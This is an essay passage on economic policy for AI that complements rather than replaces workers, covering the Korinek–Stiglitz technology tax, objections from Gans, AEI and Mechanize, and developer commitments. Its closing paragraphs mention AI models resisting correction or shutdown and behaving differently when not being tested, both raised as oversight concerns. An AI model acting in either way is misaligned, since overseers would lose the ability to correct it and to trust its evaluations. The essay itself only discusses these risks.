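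Giving workers a say replaces measurement with negotiation. Workers know things about their jobs that no benchmark covers, but the workers who negotiate already have the job and may want to keep others out. For decades, the American Medical Association has resisted letting nurse practitioners do more. Acemoglu and colleagues want to loosen licensing rules to reduce such resistance, but giving workers more say could strengthen it.

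They also want the law to give workers more control over the use of their expertise to train AI. In the American support center, the developer trained the assistant on chats by the company's best workers. Such a right would have let them demand payment or refuse. A court would have to decide whose work went into the model and what it was worth, but not whether the model complements labor. If the best workers had refused, novices would have lost the advice that made them much more productive.

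### A tax that depends on complementarity

Korinek and Stiglitz ask how a government should influence technology if it can't simply redistribute income. If it could, the best policy would be to let firms use the most productive technology and then share out the proceeds. If it can't, the choice of technology determines who earns what, and the government can do better by taxing some technologies and subsidizing others. In simplified form, the tax is

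tax = −Σ (change in a group's income × (value of an extra dollar to that group − average value))

where Σ adds up the results for all groups. Suppose the government values an extra dollar for workers at 1.5 and for machine owners at 0.5, so the average is 1.

- An automating tool raises owners' income by $10 and lowers workers' income by $4. Output rises by $6, so firms would adopt it. The tax is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = $7, so they don't.
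- An assistant raises workers' income by $5 and lowers owners' income by $1. The formula gives −$3, which is a subsidy.

To calculate this tax, the government would have to know how each technology changes hourly pay for each kind of work. In the model, pay equals marginal product, so this effect is the cross-derivative that defines labor complementarity. The theory therefore explains why complementarity matters for policy but doesn't make it easier to measure.

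The theory also shows that a product's description can mislead. Korinek and Stiglitz consider it more plausible that capital and labor are complements overall. If they are, a government that wants higher wages should favor innovations that make capital more productive over those that make labor more productive. A government that relied on a label such as "augments workers" would therefore favor the wrong innovations.

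Korinek's article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, suggests requiring some research proposals to assess the likely effects on different kinds of workers. These assessments would be forecasts, made before anyone had built the tool. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) evaluate taxes on computing power or on tokens, among other proposals. These taxes rely on quantities that are easier to count, but a token would be taxed the same whether it was used to advise a worker or to replace one.

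In a later version of the theory, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that steering is more valuable where safety nets work poorly. As technology devalues labor, the benefits of steering first grow, but beyond a threshold they decline and the best policy shifts toward redistribution. A target for complementarity could therefore be worthwhile for some years and then stop being so, even if developers still met it.

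### Objections to steering

Gans, who also criticized the definition of pro-worker AI, thinks the policy argument doesn't identify a clear market failure. Governments act on fossil fuels because the price leaves out the cost of pollution. He asks what the market fails to price in the case of AI, and he can't trace the proposed policies, which he calls a "laundry list", to any such failure.

This is a fair description of some of the policies, such as hiring AI experts. But the rent motive is a specific failure. In the earlier example, the firm gains $20 an hour by switching tools and has no reason to count the $40 the worker loses. The tax code's bias is another specific cause, and equal tax rates would address it directly. Gans could reply that high rents are themselves a distortion, since they may keep other people out of well-paid jobs. Common ownership might also be a cause, but none of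 the nine policies addresses it.

AEI makes the related objection that policymakers can't foresee how a technology will affect jobs. Cash machines seemed likely to eliminate bank tellers, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and gave tellers more customer service work. Spreadsheets led to new careers in financial analysis. AEI also argues that businesses know more than government planners about which technologies are promising, and that the government should limit itself to training, competition and safety nets.

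The objection is strongest against prizes and subsidies for particular tools, and weak against equal taxes, which require no forecast. In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), Acemoglu himself assumes that markets are best placed to experiment with new methods, but argues that the direction of technology can still be systematically distorted. AEI itself forecasts that wages will eventually rise if AI raises productivity. In the task model, whether they rise depends on how much of the work people still do.

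The start-up Mechanize rejects the goal of complementing workers. It announced in April 2025 that it was working toward "full automation of all work", as Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. In *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), its founders call the decision between assisting workers and automating their jobs "a false choice". They argue that inventions arrive soon after they become possible, whoever makes them. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent documents for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The founders also argue that societies can restrict a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but not one that gives its users an overwhelming advantage.

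Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will augment workers in the short run, because its abilities are limited. In the long run, they expect tools for workers to lose out to automation, because each tool needs a person to operate it. A cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms. They welcome this future, which they expect to bring great wealth and cures that extend life.

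Barnett and colleagues' argument about competition is hard to dismiss, and the O-ring example supports it, since the firm drops the worker once the machines are good enough and the wage is high enough. Simultaneous inventions are weaker evidence. They suggest that someone would have invented the telephone anyway, but they don't rule out policy affecting how firms use an invention or when it spreads. Barnett and colleagues accept that societies can delay technologies, and a ten-year delay matters a great deal to someone ten years from retirement. They also don't explain how people without wages would get a share of the wealth, which is the central problem in Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap.

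In a point-by-point rebuttal, the Cosmos Institute argues that people have steered technology before. It wants developers to build transformative AI that "keeps the future human", which it sees as the AI equivalent of renewable energy.

### What developers say they will build

Acemoglu doesn't expect governments alone to change AI's direction. At a panel described in The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), he argued that researchers in the industry also need to change their priorities.

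The founders of the start-up Humans&, who include the Stanford psychologist and computer scientist Noah Goodman, have a different aim. The company had just over 20 employees and a valuation of $4.4 billion when eWeek profiled it in *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers*. Scale Venture Partners, one of its investors, says on its page *Humans&* that the goal is to train models that help users clarify what they want, propose plans, negotiate tradeoffs and keep track of context over long projects, instead of optimizing them to complete a task in a single turn.

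This is close to what CollabLLM's reward encourages, extended to longer projects. It describes how an assistant should behave in a conversation, which a developer could test, but it includes no commitment about wages, expertise or the number of people a customer employs. A model that keeps track of a long project and negotiates tradeoffs would also be useful to a firm that wanted one manager to do the work of a whole team. Investors who valued the company at $4.4 billion will presumably want it to sell to that firm too.

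Microsoft has published a more detailed commitment, but it is to keep AI under human control rather than to complement workers. In September 2026, the company released a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to guide the development of its own models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the draft, models must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways people can understand. Any violation counts as a failure, even if the model completes its task. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, said the company would use the code to train its models after six weeks of public comment (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*).

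These requirements specify human control, which is different from complementing workers. A company could replace 1,000 support workers with AI agents and still fully meet the shutdown requirement, as long as every agent stopped whenever the one remaining supervisor told it to. An assistant that raised its users' wages would also violate the code if it resisted being switched off.

Control is also easier to test than labor complementarity. An evaluator can tell a model to stop and see whether it does, though the model might behave differently when it isn't being tested. No such test exists for complementarity, which also depends on how the customer uses the model.
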